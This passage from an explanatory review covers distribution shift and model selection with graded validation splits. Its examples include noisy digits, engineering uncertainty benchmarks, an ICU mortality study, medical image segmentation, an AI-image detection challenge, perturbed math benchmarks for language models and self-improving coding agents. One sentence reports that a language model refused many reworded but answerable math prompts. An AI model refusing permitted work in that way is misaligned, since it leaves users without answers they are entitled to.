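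Li and colleagues suggest that Gaussian noise is very rare in the images used for pretraining. The rotation results gave some support for this, as the pretrained networks were only slightly worse than those trained from scratch at small and moderate angles, and much better at large ones. However, the later search of web images by Li, Klein and colleagues suggests that noise in general wasn't that rare, though noisy pictures of handwritten digits may have been.

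The comparison with training from scratch also varies both the pretraining and the set of trainable parameters. The networks trained from scratch could adjust all their parameters to the digits, while the pretrained ones could adjust only the final classifier. The results are therefore stronger evidence against fitting a linear classifier on clean data alone than against pretraining.

On photographs of 15 kinds of bird, the networks pretrained on ImageNet were generally more robust than CLIP to noise and reduced resolution. With classifiers fitted on clean photographs, the ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 97.7 per cent on clean photographs and 61.7 per cent at s = 4 on the noise scale, compared with 93.8 and 46.5 per cent for CLIP. But all the bird photographs came from ImageNet, and those used to fit the classifiers came from its training set. The ImageNet networks had probably learned to tell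 these species apart from the same pictures, which gave them an advantage unrelated to how well pretraining transfers to a new task.

### Contrary and later results

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2022) describes models above the accuracy-on-the-line trend as "exceedingly rare", but accuracy on the noisy digits doesn't follow that trend closely. Among the small networks chosen on clean digits, ordinary training scored 99.4 per cent at s = 0 and IB-IRM scored 99.1, but at s = 6 ordinary training scored 12.9 per cent and IB-IRM scored 36.6.

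The two findings are compatible, because the 2022 work studied natural shifts, and Miller and colleagues had already found Gaussian noise to be an exception. The brittleness of the digit models is therefore weak evidence about how models handle data from new hospitals or cameras.

In a similar experiment, *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) applied ten levels of impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, to regions of different sizes in CIFAR-10 photographs. The model used TENT, a method that adjusts a network to unlabelled test images. As the noise got stronger, accuracy fell sharply and eventually collapsed when the noise covered a large region, but stayed almost constant when it covered a small one.

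This fits the idea that networks fail when noise destroys the local detail they use, since a small noisy patch leaves the detail elsewhere intact. It also means noise strength alone can be a misleading measure of severity. The experiment covered only one adaptation method, so it can't show whether the ranking of models changes.

Larger networks may not solve the problem either. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) tested small and large versions of two kinds of graph network, which make predictions from data about connected items. Performance collapsed in all four networks when the average of the input features shifted by five standard deviations and their spread also changed. One large network fitted familiar data exceptionally well, but its mean squared error rose 48-fold under the shift, to 165 ± 123.

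Size did matter for the digits. With ordinary training, ResNet-50 was about twice as accurate as the small network at s = 6. The graph networks were tested only at a shift of five standard deviations, which is extreme, so the results can't show whether the larger ones would have degraded less than the smaller ones under a milder shift.

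## Graded shift in engineering and medical data

Engineers and doctors usually deal with shifts that they can measure but not control, such as the age of concrete or a change of hospital, whereas Li and colleagues could set the noise on their digits to any level. Only one study in this section, a clinical one from 2021, selected models using data from conditions between those of training and test. An engineering study and a study of medical images, both from 2026, used clean validation data, so their results show where an intermediate validation set might improve model selection.

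### Seven engineering datasets

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal and colleagues compared 12 prediction methods on seven public datasets. For each dataset, they chose a condition under which engineers might use a model beyond its training data. The table shows the hard shift, the most severe of their three levels.

| Dataset | Quantity to predict | Training data | Test data |
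|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Compressive strength | Up to 28 days old | Over 28 days old |
| Energy | Heating load of a building | Glazing area up to 25% | Glazing area of 40% |
| Power plant | Electrical output | Coolest 75% of hours | Hottest 25% of hours |
| Yacht | Resistance of the hull | Froude number (speed relative to hull length) up to 0.35 | Froude number above 0.35 |
| Naval | Decay of a gas-turbine compressor | Up to 21 knots | 24 to 27 knots |
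| Turbofan | Remaining life of an engine | Engines with compressor faults | Engines with compressor and fan faults |
| Air quality | Carbon monoxide in a city street | Before 1 December 2004 | From 1 December 2004 |

In the first five datasets, the hard shift requires extrapolation, because the test values of an input lie outside the training range. In the last two, the inputs mostly stay within the training range, but their relation to the answer changes. For example, winter weather and ageing alter how the air-quality sensors respond to carbon monoxide.

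At the lowest level there is no shift, and a random split divides the data on the training side of the cut-off. The middle level, called the soft shift, has no cut-off. For most datasets, each record goes into the training data with probability

1 / (1 + e^(1.5z)),

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the record's temperature, age or other shift variable exceeds the average. An average record has a 50 per cent chance of going into training. The chance is 18 per cent for a record one standard deviation above the average and 5 per cent for a record two above. The remaining records form the test set. High values are therefore rare in training but not absent.

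### Prediction intervals and coverage

Lawal and colleagues studied methods that give a range as well as a single prediction. A 95 per cent prediction interval, such as 30 to 40 megapascals for the strength of a concrete sample, should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. Coverage is the share of test cases whose true value falls inside the interval.

A method can get perfect coverage with uselessly wide intervals, so the researchers also used the Winkler score, for which lower is better. For a 95 per cent interval, the score is the interval's width, plus 40 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval if the value falls outside it. The interval from 30 to 40 scores 10 if the true strength is 36, and 10 + 40 × 2 = 90 if it is 42. An interval from 0 to 100 scores 100 in both cases.

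Four of the 12 methods are conformal, which means they set the width of their intervals using errors on held-out data. The simplest fits a model to 80 per cent of the training records and measures its errors on the other 20 per cent. If 95 per cent of those errors are below about 5 megapascals, every later interval extends 5 megapascals either side of the prediction. This guarantees an average coverage of at least 95 per cent as long as the held-out and test records come from the same distribution, which they don't under a shift.

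### Coverage at three levels of shift

The table gives each method's coverage, averaged over the seven datasets. The last column is the average width of the method's intervals under hard shift, as a share of the quantity's full range.

| Method | How it sets the interval | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Fits a curve whose uncertainty grows away from the data | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
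| Bayesian neural network | Samples 100 networks from a learned distribution | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Runs one network 100 times with random units switched off | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | Combines five networks with different random starts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| NGBoost | Predicts a mean and a spread with decision trees | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
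| Quantile forest | Takes the spread of similar training examples in decision trees | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| LightGBM quantile | Predicts both limits with decision trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Quantile network | Predicts both limits with a neural network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Split conformal | Adds a fixed margin to a prediction from decision trees | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
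| Conformal quantile | Widens the LightGBM limits | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | Rescales the Gaussian process's intervals | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Weighted conformal quantile | Gives more weight to held-out records that resemble the test data | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88, where it answers | 0.36 |

Without a shift, the conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of the test cases on every dataset. Under hard shift, the 11 methods that always give an interval had mean coverages of 0.40 to 0.75. The conformal Gaussian process had the highest, but its intervals spanned two-thirds of the full range on average. Mean coverage was lower under extrapolation (0.46 across five datasets) than under a changed relation between inputs and answer (0.81 across the other two).

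Under soft shift, coverage in the worst subgroup was 0.05 to 0.10 below the mean for all but two methods. In three of the datasets, the subgroups are bands of the shift variable itself, and coverage was lowest in the band furthest from the training data.

The weighted conformal method uses importance weights and abstains when the held-out records provide too little information about a test case. Under hard shift it abstained on 85 per cent of cases on average, and on 98 per cent in the extrapolation datasets. Abstaining is sensible there, but the remaining answers can still be unreliable. On the concrete data, the method answered only 3 per cent of cases, and its intervals contained the true value in only 67 per cent of those.

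Lawal and colleagues ranked the 11 other methods by Winkler score and found no systematic difference between them under hard shift. This is weak evidence that the shift disrupted the ranking, because they found none without a shift either, and a test on seven datasets has little power.

The turbofan data also show that coverage can fall when records from one source item are in two partitions, even without a shift. Each engine contributes many records. When the researchers drew the held-out records at random, the same engines also appeared in the data used to fit the model, and split conformal's coverage of new engines fell from 0.96 to 0.90. The model's errors on these shared engines were smaller than its errors on new ones, so the margin was too narrow.

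### Why decision trees fail beyond their training range

A decision tree sorts examples by a series of thresholds, such as whether a building's glazing exceeds 20 per cent, and predicts a typical value for each resulting group. Every building above the highest glazing threshold goes into the same group. The prediction therefore stays constant as glazing increases beyond the training range, even when hundreds of trees are combined.

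In the energy dataset, the models trained on buildings with up to 25 per cent glazing. In one run, two tree-based methods predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre at 40 per cent glazing, the same as at 25 per cent. The true average was 25.4, and the deep ensemble, which continued the upward trend, predicted 24.5. The five tree-based methods that always give a prediction covered the true value for only 2 to 4 per cent of the test buildings. On the yacht data, where resistance rises steeply with speed, they covered it in no test cases.

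A conformal margin offers little protection. Suppose that the true value rises by r for each unit of the shift variable v, and that the model's prediction is correct up to a, the end of the training range. Beyond a, the tree's error is r(v − a), so an interval with a margin of q on each side stops covering the true value at

v = a + q/r.

In the energy example, the load rises by about 0.17 for each percentage point of glazing. A margin of 1 would fail at about 31 per cent glazing, well below 40 per cent.

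Clean validation can't detect this problem, because every validation building is within the range where the trees work. A graded split could detect it if developers trained on buildings with less than 25 per cent glazing, validated on those with 25 per cent and tested on those with 40 per cent. The trees' predictions would already be constant on the validation buildings, so a model that followed the trend would have an advantage there.

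Other failures would be harder to detect at a moderate distance from the training data. A Gaussian process returns to a default value far from its training data, and at 40 per cent glazing its average prediction was 21.9, which was worse than the trees' average. It may still follow the trend close to the training data, in which case a good score at 25 per cent would be weak evidence of a good score at 40 per cent.

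### Gains from tuning on unshifted data

For most methods, Lawal and colleagues tried eight settings, including the default, and kept the one with the best Winkler score on a fifth of the training records. They then checked whether larger improvements over the default in validation went with larger improvements in the test. Eight tuned methods, seven datasets and five repetitions gave 280 comparisons at each level.

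| Test data | Correlation between validation gain and test gain | Cases in which the tuned model beat the default |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft shift | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard shift | 0.04 | 49% |

Under hard shift, tuning was about as likely to hurt as to help, and its effects were often large. For Gaussian processes, the researchers tuned the kernel, the formula that determines how quickly the influence of a training example fades with distance. Data from inside the training range can't show how a kernel will behave outside it. On the naval data, the tuned kernel reduced the conformal Gaussian process's coverage from 1.00 to 0.54 and made its Winkler score 419 per cent worse. On the energy data, tuning raised coverage from 0.25 to 0.72 and improved the score by 60 per cent.

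The 280 comparisons come from only seven datasets, so they are not independent, and the exact correlations are less certain than they would be with 280 independent comparisons. The results also describe improvements over a default, not the ranking of all the candidates, and don't give the selection regret.

More importantly for graded splits, the researchers did all their tuning on clean validation data, so nobody chose a model on the soft shift and then used it on the hard one. The published scores can't show how well that would work, because the researchers retrained every model for the soft shift on a different sample, which for most datasets included some records from beyond the hard cut-off. Moderately perturbed validation data greatly improved model choice for the noisy digits, but this hasn't been tested for concrete or turbines.

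### A clinical validation set between training and test

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, chose models using validation data with an intermediate level of shift. They used the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States, about 11 per cent of whom died in hospital. The models predicted these deaths from the first 48 hours of each stay. The training data came from the Midwest, West and Northeast, the validation data from hospitals with no recorded region, and the test data from the South.

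The researchers added a misleading feature to every record by copying the outcome, died or survived, and flipping some values. In the most extreme setting, they flipped none of the values in one training region, 10 per cent in another and 20 per cent in the third. They flipped 50 per cent in the validation data and 90 per cent in the test data. The feature therefore predicted the outcome well in training, no better than chance in validation and usually wrongly in the test. In two milder settings, they flipped an average of 30 or 50 per cent of the training values and left the validation and test data as they were.

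They compared ordinary training with seven specialised methods. For each method they trained ten models with random settings, then chose one by its score on either held-out patients from the training regions or the intermediate validation data. They repeated this five times. The score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows test scores, with averages over the eight methods calculated from the published results.

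| Average share flipped in training | Ordinary training, clean validation | Ordinary training, intermediate validation | All eight methods, clean validation | All eight methods, intermediate validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.353 | 0.685 |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.696 | 0.718 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.860 |

In the extreme setting, intermediate validation raised every method's score by at least 0.26. The validation data mattered more than the training method. Ordinary training with intermediate validation scored 0.678, while the best specialised method with clean validation scored 0.400. The chosen models still relied somewhat on the misleading feature, since ordinary training without that feature scored about 0.87.

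The benefit shrank as the misleading feature became weaker in the training data. At 30 per cent, the average gain was 0.02, and two methods did slightly worse. At 50 per cent, the feature was, on average, as uninformative in the training data as in the validation data, so the validation set was no longer intermediate and there was nothing to gain.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added noise to patients' recorded weight. In the training data, the noise tended to raise the weight of patients who died. It was unrelated to the outcome in the validation data, and in the test data it tended to lower the weight of patients who died. In one of the two settings with the strongest correlation, using the intermediate validation data raised the average score from 0.21 to 0.46, which is still worse than guessing. In a setting with a weaker correlation and more variation between the training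 regions, the choice of validation data made almost no difference (the averages were 0.583 and 0.585).

A third experiment was closer to what might happen in practice because it used genuine records and changed only which ones were kept. The death rate in the training data was 60 to 80 per cent for men and 5 to 15 per cent for women. It was 30 per cent for both sexes in the validation data, and 10 per cent for men and 50 per cent for women in the test data. Intermediate validation raised the average score from 0.65 to 0.68 when the models were given the patient's sex, and by less than 0.01 when they weren't.

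There was no gain on unmodified data. Using the separate validation hospitals changed the score for ordinary training from 0.879 to 0.871. The shift to the South was probably small, since a model trained on southern patients did no better there. The chest X-rays did have a real shift, from two American hospitals to one in Spain. The validation images came from a third American hospital, and selecting models on them lowered the score for ordinary training from 0.862 to 0.845. Conditions at this third hospital may not have been intermediate between those in the training and test data.

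Zhang and colleagues remark that the advantage of intermediate validation was expected, because they had designed the validation data to provide it. They knew which feature would mislead the models and weakened it, whereas a hospital would have to guess. The study also has no oracle selection, so it doesn't show how close the candidate chosen by intermediate validation came to the best of the ten.

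### Choosing settings for medical image segmentation

In *Medical Image Segmentation*, Kutlusan and Li compared networks that outline polyps in the bowel, tumours in breast ultrasound and lesions on skin. They adapted DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million natural images, and trained from scratch two versions of U-Net, a standard design for this task. They always chose settings on images from the training source, then tested the models on eight other collections, most from different institutions. Their scores measure overlap with the correct outline, with 1 being a perfect match.

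Five of the six searches mentioned earlier varied the learning rate, and one varied how much of DINOv2 was adapted. In all but one search, the setting chosen by validation was not the best for at least one test set. The search that adapted DINOv2 to polyps by adjusting only the constants added in each layer shows how much this mattered. Its shifted test sets are CVC-ColonDB, ETIS and CVC-T.

| Learning rate | Validation | CVC-ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | Average of the three |
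|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.744 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.709 |
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 | 0.757 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 | 0.736 |

A rate of 0.001 scored best on the validation data, and the validation scores put all four rates in the same order as the average over the three sets. The order stays the same without CVC-T, whose images all also appear in CVC-ColonDB.

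When Kutlusan and Li repeated one run with the same random seed, the score changed by up to 0.013, so they don't interpret smaller differences. For example, the chosen rate scored 0.009 below the best rate on CVC-ColonDB. It also scored 0.005 below the best on an unshifted test set, so such gaps can occur without any shift. In the skin search, the chosen rate scored 0.008 below the best on one test set and 0.002 below on average. Kutlusan and Li conclude that the best setting in validation isn't the best for every hospital, but that their searches don't show that choosing it measurably lowers the score.

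The miss was slightly larger in one search, on breast images. Validation scores kept rising as the researchers adapted more of DINOv2, but scores on the outside collections did not. Their figures imply that the highest level of adaptation they tried scored about 0.018 below the next highest level on one outside collection. Averaged over both collections, the difference was about 0.011, again within the variation between runs.

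Validation scores were less reliable for choosing between types of network. On the 54 breast validation images, a U-Net with extra shortcut connections scored 0.824 and the adapted DINOv2 scored 0.803. On the two outside collections, the U-Net scored 0.646 and 0.598, and DINOv2 scored 0.713 and 0.705. Developers who relied on the validation score alone would have chosen the U-Net, with a regret of at least 0.067 on one collection and 0.107 on the other. Efthymiadis and colleagues similarly found that clean validation was adequate for choosing a learning rate but poor for some other choices. However, the breast validation set is small, and the researchers had also used it to decide when to stop training.

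Validation on an outside collection would have been better than clean validation for breast images, because DINOv2 led on both outside collections and choosing on either would have given the right answer for the other. For polyps, it could have been much worse. The networks did worse on ETIS than on CVC-ColonDB at every learning rate, so developers might treat CVC-ColonDB as a moderate shift and ETIS as a heavy one. Choosing the rate on CVC-ColonDB would give 0.003, which has the worst score on ETIS and a regret of 0.118, while clean validation would have picked the best rate for ETIS. However, the 0.003 rate's lead on CVC-ColonDB was too small to be meaningful.

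Medical collections are also hard to rank by severity of shift. Kutlusan and Li used features from the pretrained network to measure each test set's distance from the training images. CVC-T was the furthest polyp set, at 0.200 compared with 0.113 for CVC-ColonDB, yet it was the easiest of the shifted sets. A graded split based on this distance would have put the easiest images in the test partition.

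### When the new hospital has no labels

Hospitals often have images from the place where they will use a model but nobody to label them. Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, studied how to choose a model in this situation, using brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. They trained over 80,000 models with methods that adapt a model to unlabelled images from a new source, and compared 13 rules for choosing among the models without labels from that source.

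Across 11 shifts, the model chosen by the best rule was on average 6.4 points, and at most 10.6 points, less accurate than the oracle choice. No rule was reliable everywhere. The researchers used the missing labels to identify the best rule for each shift, so a hospital that had to pick a rule in advance could expect a larger gap.

In one transfer between two collections of brain scans, oracle selection reached 93.2 per cent accuracy. The best rule reached 85.7 per cent, and clean validation, which chooses by the error on the original source, reached 84.4 per cent. Part of this gap is probably luck, since Xiong and colleagues picked the oracle model from over a thousand checkpoints by its accuracy on only about 80 scans in each round. They also tried labelling a few images from the new source and combining the predictions of several chosen models, and both approaches narrowed the gap without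 closing it.

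## Use in image detection, language models and agents

Entrants in the NTIRE 2026 challenge, a competition held alongside a computer-vision conference, had to distinguish AI-generated pictures from real photographs, even when the images had been cropped, blurred or compressed. The organisers built the data in stages that were meant to get harder, much as in a graded split. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20 teams submitted valid final entries, and gives scores for the top nine.

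### Stages of the NTIRE challenge

| Stage | Images | Generators (proprietary) | Kinds of distortion | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | About 277,000 | 20 (0) | 12 | Gaussian blur, white noise, JPEG compression |
| Validation | 10,000 | 9 (2) | 19 | Motion blur, pixelation, random cropping |
| Harder validation | 2,500 | 7 (2) | 19 | Neural compression, a watermark attack |
| Public test | 2,500 | 10 (5) | 22 | A second watermark attack, inserted invisible watermarks |
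| Private test | 2,500 | 10 (5) | 24 | Glass blur, JPEG followed by JPEG 2000 |

For training, the organisers supplied a program that applies the 12 kinds of distortion. They themselves distorted half of the images in the validation and test sets. They applied one to five distortions in a row to each of these images, from different groups such as noise, blur and compression, and chose the strength of each at random.

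The stages therefore differ mainly in the kinds of distortion, not in how many the organisers stacked or how strong they were. The same test set can include an image with one light blur and another with five strong distortions. The published scores combine the results for all these images, so they don't give a degradation curve.

The later stages add neural compression, in which a network encodes a picture compactly and then rebuilds it, and watermark attacks, which make small calculated changes to erase a hidden mark. The organisers ran their own detectors on distorted images to find the hardest kinds of distortion, which is similar to using pilot models to set a scale. Neural compression is a borderline case of a perturbation that leaves the correct answer unchanged, because a compressed photograph still counts as real even though a neural network has produced every pixel in it.

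### Scores on undistorted and distorted images

The scores are the same type as in the intensive-care study, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The organisers ranked teams by their average score on the distorted halves of the two tests.

| Team | Undistorted, average of both tests | Distorted, public test | Distorted, private test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MICV | 0.997 | 0.974 | 0.971 |
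| Ant International | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.971 |
| TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| INTSIG | 0.985 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| UESTC | 0.973 | 0.856 | 0.880 |
| Reagvis Labs | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.873 |
| PSU | 0.923 | 0.833 | 0.848 |
| Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.830 | 0.837 |

(The published average for INTSIG on undistorted images is 0.990, but its two scores average 0.985.)

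Shallow Real ranked third on undistorted images, scoring 0.995, and ninth on distorted ones, with an average of 0.834. Newer generators can't explain this fall, because both halves of each test include the same generators. Of the 36 pairs of teams, 8 changed order between undistorted and distorted images. MICV led on both, so choosing the detector with the highest undistorted score from all nine would have led to no regret. Without the top two teams, the same rule would have picked Shallow Real over TeleAI-TeleGuard, with a regret of about 0.09.

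The ranking on distorted images hardly changed between the public and private tests. Only MICV and Ant International swapped places, and they were less than 0.001 apart both times. However, the private test reused all 22 kinds of distortion from the public test and half of its generators, so this is weak evidence that a ranking would stay the same if the distortions were much more severe.

It isn't clear that the private test was more severe than the public test, although it had more kinds of distortion and newer generators. Seven of the nine teams scored higher on the distorted images in the private test than on those in the public test, by between 0.007 and 0.026. Six of the seven also scored higher on the undistorted private images, so the images themselves may have been easier. Chance could also explain much of the difference. Each test has about 1,250 distorted images, so a score of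 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.01, and the difference between two such scores has one of about 0.014. The seven increases are not independent evidence, because every team was scored on the same images.

Gushchin and colleagues don't report the teams' validation scores, so their results can't show whether either validation stage ranked the detectors in the same order as the tests did. Whether the rankings match is the main question for a graded split.

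### What changed besides the distortions

The generators changed along with the distortions. All the generators in the official training data were open-source, while half of those in each test were proprietary. If a detector does worse at a later stage, either change could be the cause. The organisers could isolate the effect of the distortions by applying every stage's distortions to pictures from one fixed set of generators.

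Many teams also trained on strong distortions. Ant International prepared its training images at four levels, from clean images to ones with six stacked distortions, one more than any test image received. The team vincentlc distorted every training image. MICV added millions of outside images, including some from Nano Banana Pro, a generator that the organisers reserved for the public test. For these teams, the test data was not much further from the training data than the validation data was, and in some respects it was closer.

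Training on distortions doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Shallow Real used the official distortion program too. The teams also differed in network size and amount of training data, so the ranking shows which complete systems worked best but not which training method made them robust.

TeleAI-TeleGuard inspected the validation set, then added speckle noise, colour casts and moiré patterns to its training images. It also made its training distortions stronger. Inspecting the validation set gave the team information that a strict graded split would have kept out of training. None of the three additions is named in the list of test distortions, so any benefit in the test probably came from greater general robustness.

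Two teams used distorted validation images to choose their models. PSU kept the checkpoint with the highest weighted average of its scores on distorted images (weight 0.7) and clean images (weight 0.3). Reagvis Labs combined several networks and kept each addition only if it raised the score on distorted images. PSU ranked eighth and Reagvis Labs seventh, but these ranks aren't evidence against their selection rules. Testing the rules would require comparing the teams' choices with those that clean validation images would have led to from the same candidates.

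### Choosing prompts, checkpoints and fine-tuning runs

Developers who use language models often choose among prompts, checkpoints or fine-tuning runs. In a graded split, they might fine-tune a model on plainly worded mathematics problems, choose a checkpoint using lightly reworded ones, and test it on heavily reworded ones. Choosing only a prompt requires no training, but any worked examples in the prompt should come from the training partition. All rewrites of a problem must stay in the same partition. The developers usually can't call the model clean-trained, because its pretraining may have included similar rewrites.

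Mathematics problems suit this design because a program can check a numerical answer. But some published rewrites are perturbations and others are new problems.

| What the rewrite changes | Correct response | Role in a graded split |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, spelling, layout or irrelevant text | The original answer | A perturbation |
| The numbers, but not the method | A new answer | A variant with an updated label |
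| The method needed | A new answer | A different and often harder problem |
| Whether the problem has an answer | To point out that it has none | A separate test of recognising unanswerable questions |

### Rewrites that keep the answer

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built a five-level scale from 100 school word problems. A language model rewrote each problem in six ways that keep the answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, changed formatting, irrelevant sentences, padding and conflicting instructions. For the first five, Golsefid set the level by how much of the text had changed, which is better than relying on the level requested from the rewriting model. However, a paraphrase may change most of the characters without making the problem harder.

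Two small models clearly swap ranks in the results. The scores are accuracies in per cent. For the rewrites, Golsefid gives more weight to problems whose text changed more.

| Problems | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| With typing errors | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| With irrelevant sentences | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| With padding | 64.8 | 77.6 |

Someone choosing between these models for padded problems would pick the wrong one if they validated on the original problems or on typing errors, with a regret of 12.8 points. Validating on moderate padding might have led to the right choice, but the published results don't give each model's accuracy at each level. The size of the reversal is also uncertain, because phi4-mini oddly did better with padding than without it. A stronger model, o4-mini, scored highest on all six kinds of rewrite, so including it among the candidates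 would have removed the regret. None of the models in the study was among the strongest of 2026.

Two leading models from early 2026 lost little accuracy on much stranger rewrites. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 reversible changes to problems from AIME, an American competition for school students. The changes kept every number, and the prompts included instructions for undoing most of them. Average accuracy fell by 3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 47 and 53 per cent for two smaller open models. It fell by 52 per cent for Claude 4.6 Opus, mainly because the model refused to answer many of the altered prompts. A developer who needs answers should count these refusals as failures, but they are not evidence that the model couldn't solve the problems.

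The benchmark applies each change at a single strength, but three of the changes could form a scale. These three mix the problem with an unrelated one, alternating by line, word or character. A developer could validate on problems mixed by word and test on problems mixed by character. This test would be too hard for some of the open models, which solved none of the problems mixed by character.

As with image noise, changes that look alike to people can affect a model differently. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99 per cent when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65 per cent when it ran up and down the columns.

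### Rewrites that change the problem

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. The Simple version has a new answer but needs the same method. The Hard version makes a small change to the text that stops the original method from working. For example, one original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen from a round table of ten were sitting together, which is 1/12. In the Hard version, the three are chosen in order, and the second must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. This changes the answer to 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the two problems as the same and answered 1/12.

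The best of the 18 models, o1-mini, solved 94.3 per cent of the original problems, 95.0 per cent of the Simple versions and 78.5 per cent of the Hard ones. The Hard problems need more advanced mathematics, so the fall doesn't measure brittleness alone. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40 per cent of them to memorized methods.

In their table, ranking models by their scores on the original problems put 9 of the 153 pairs in the wrong order for the Hard problems, while ranking them on the Simple versions put only 3 in the wrong order. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat GPT-4-turbo by 1.8 points on the originals but trailed it by 3.6 on the Simple versions and by 7.2 on the Hard ones. This is only modest support for choosing models on mild rewrites, because many of the gaps are small for a test with 279 problems. Also, o1-mini was best on all three versions,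 so either ranking would have picked the best model for the Hard problems.

These scores date from February 2025. Models have since come close to perfect scores on ordinary problems of this type. The top score on Vals AI's *MATH 500* leaderboard was 96.4 per cent in January 2026, and Vals AI no longer tests new models on it. Like the clean digits, the original problems are now so easy that they no longer separate the best models, so mild rewrites have become more useful for validation.

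Unanswerable questions should have their own score. Golsefid includes them in the same five levels as the perturbations, although their levels represent different types of question rather than increasing severity. At the fifth level, which includes impossible premises, o4-mini's overall accuracy fell from 98 to 65 per cent. Much of this fall came from the impossible premises, which o4-mini and two other models handled correctly in 7 to 8 per cent of cases. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of word problems in Bangla, one model solved 89.8 per cent of reworded problems, but no model scored above 31.8 per cent on problems that lacked a necessary fact.

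Combining the two types can also mislabel a model. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, asked competitors to predict whether a model that solves a problem will also solve rewritten versions of it. Successful predictions would help developers choose between equally accurate models. On one model, two simple methods based on its internal signals were right up to 58 and 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

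*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), an entry for this challenge, applies the label "spurious" if any of seven families of rewrites lowers a model's accuracy on a problem by at least 25 points. One family adds a contradictory premise, so a model could receive the label only because it missed the contradiction, even if it solved every rewrite that left the answer unchanged.

### Agents that improve their own programs

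An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. In *RSI-PDEbench*, Lu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 256 measurements of a physical quantity, such as heat spreading through a material. The agents had to identify the equation behind the measurements and write a program to solve it. In the researchers' self-improving system, the agent also revises its instructions and notes, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. The system normally keeps a revision only if it reduces the error on validation cases.

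| Setting | Training cases | Validation cases | Test cases | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 42 | 42 | 210 | New noise-free cases from the same 42 templates |
| Noisy | 22 | 18 | 160 | New cases, with noise at 50% of the signal's typical size in all three partitions |
| Hard-OOD | 20 | 20 | 278 | 188 cases from unseen templates and 90 with coefficients outside the development range |

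None of these settings is a graded split. In Full and Noisy, all three partitions have the same amount of noise. In Hard-OOD, the validation cases come from the same 20 templates as the training cases, and only the test cases are shifted.

The next table shows the percentage of test cases solved. The first figure is for an agent with standard coding tools (Claude Code or Codex), and the second is for the self-improving system.

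| Model | Full | Noisy | Hard-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 91.9 / 93.3 | 47.5 / 75.0 | 88.1 / 91.4 |
| GPT-6.1 | 90.0 / 91.9 | 56.3 / 60.6 | 93.9 / 93.9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 87.1 / 89.0 | 57.5 / 61.3 | 80.6 / 85.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2 / 49.5 | 51.9 / 58.1 | 29.1 / 36.7 |

With standard tools, Opus 5.5 was first on Full and last on Noisy. Choosing it for noisy data because of its Full score would mean scoring 10 points below the best model. With the self-improving system, it was first on both, so the best model on Noisy depended on the tools.

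The reversal doesn't show what would happen to a program chosen on clean data and then used on noisy data, because the agents developed new programs for each setting using data with that setting's noise. Most of the results also come from a single run. In three runs with standard tools, Opus 5.5 solved between 187 and 198 of the 210 Full cases, a spread larger than its lead over GPT-6.1. In the Noisy setting, the researchers told only some models how much noise to expect.

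The benchmark provides evidence about overfitting. Each experiment allows up to 90 validation submissions, and the Full setting has only 42 validation cases. With standard tools, GPT-6.1's success rate was 10 points higher on the validation cases than on the test cases, even though the test conditions were no harder.

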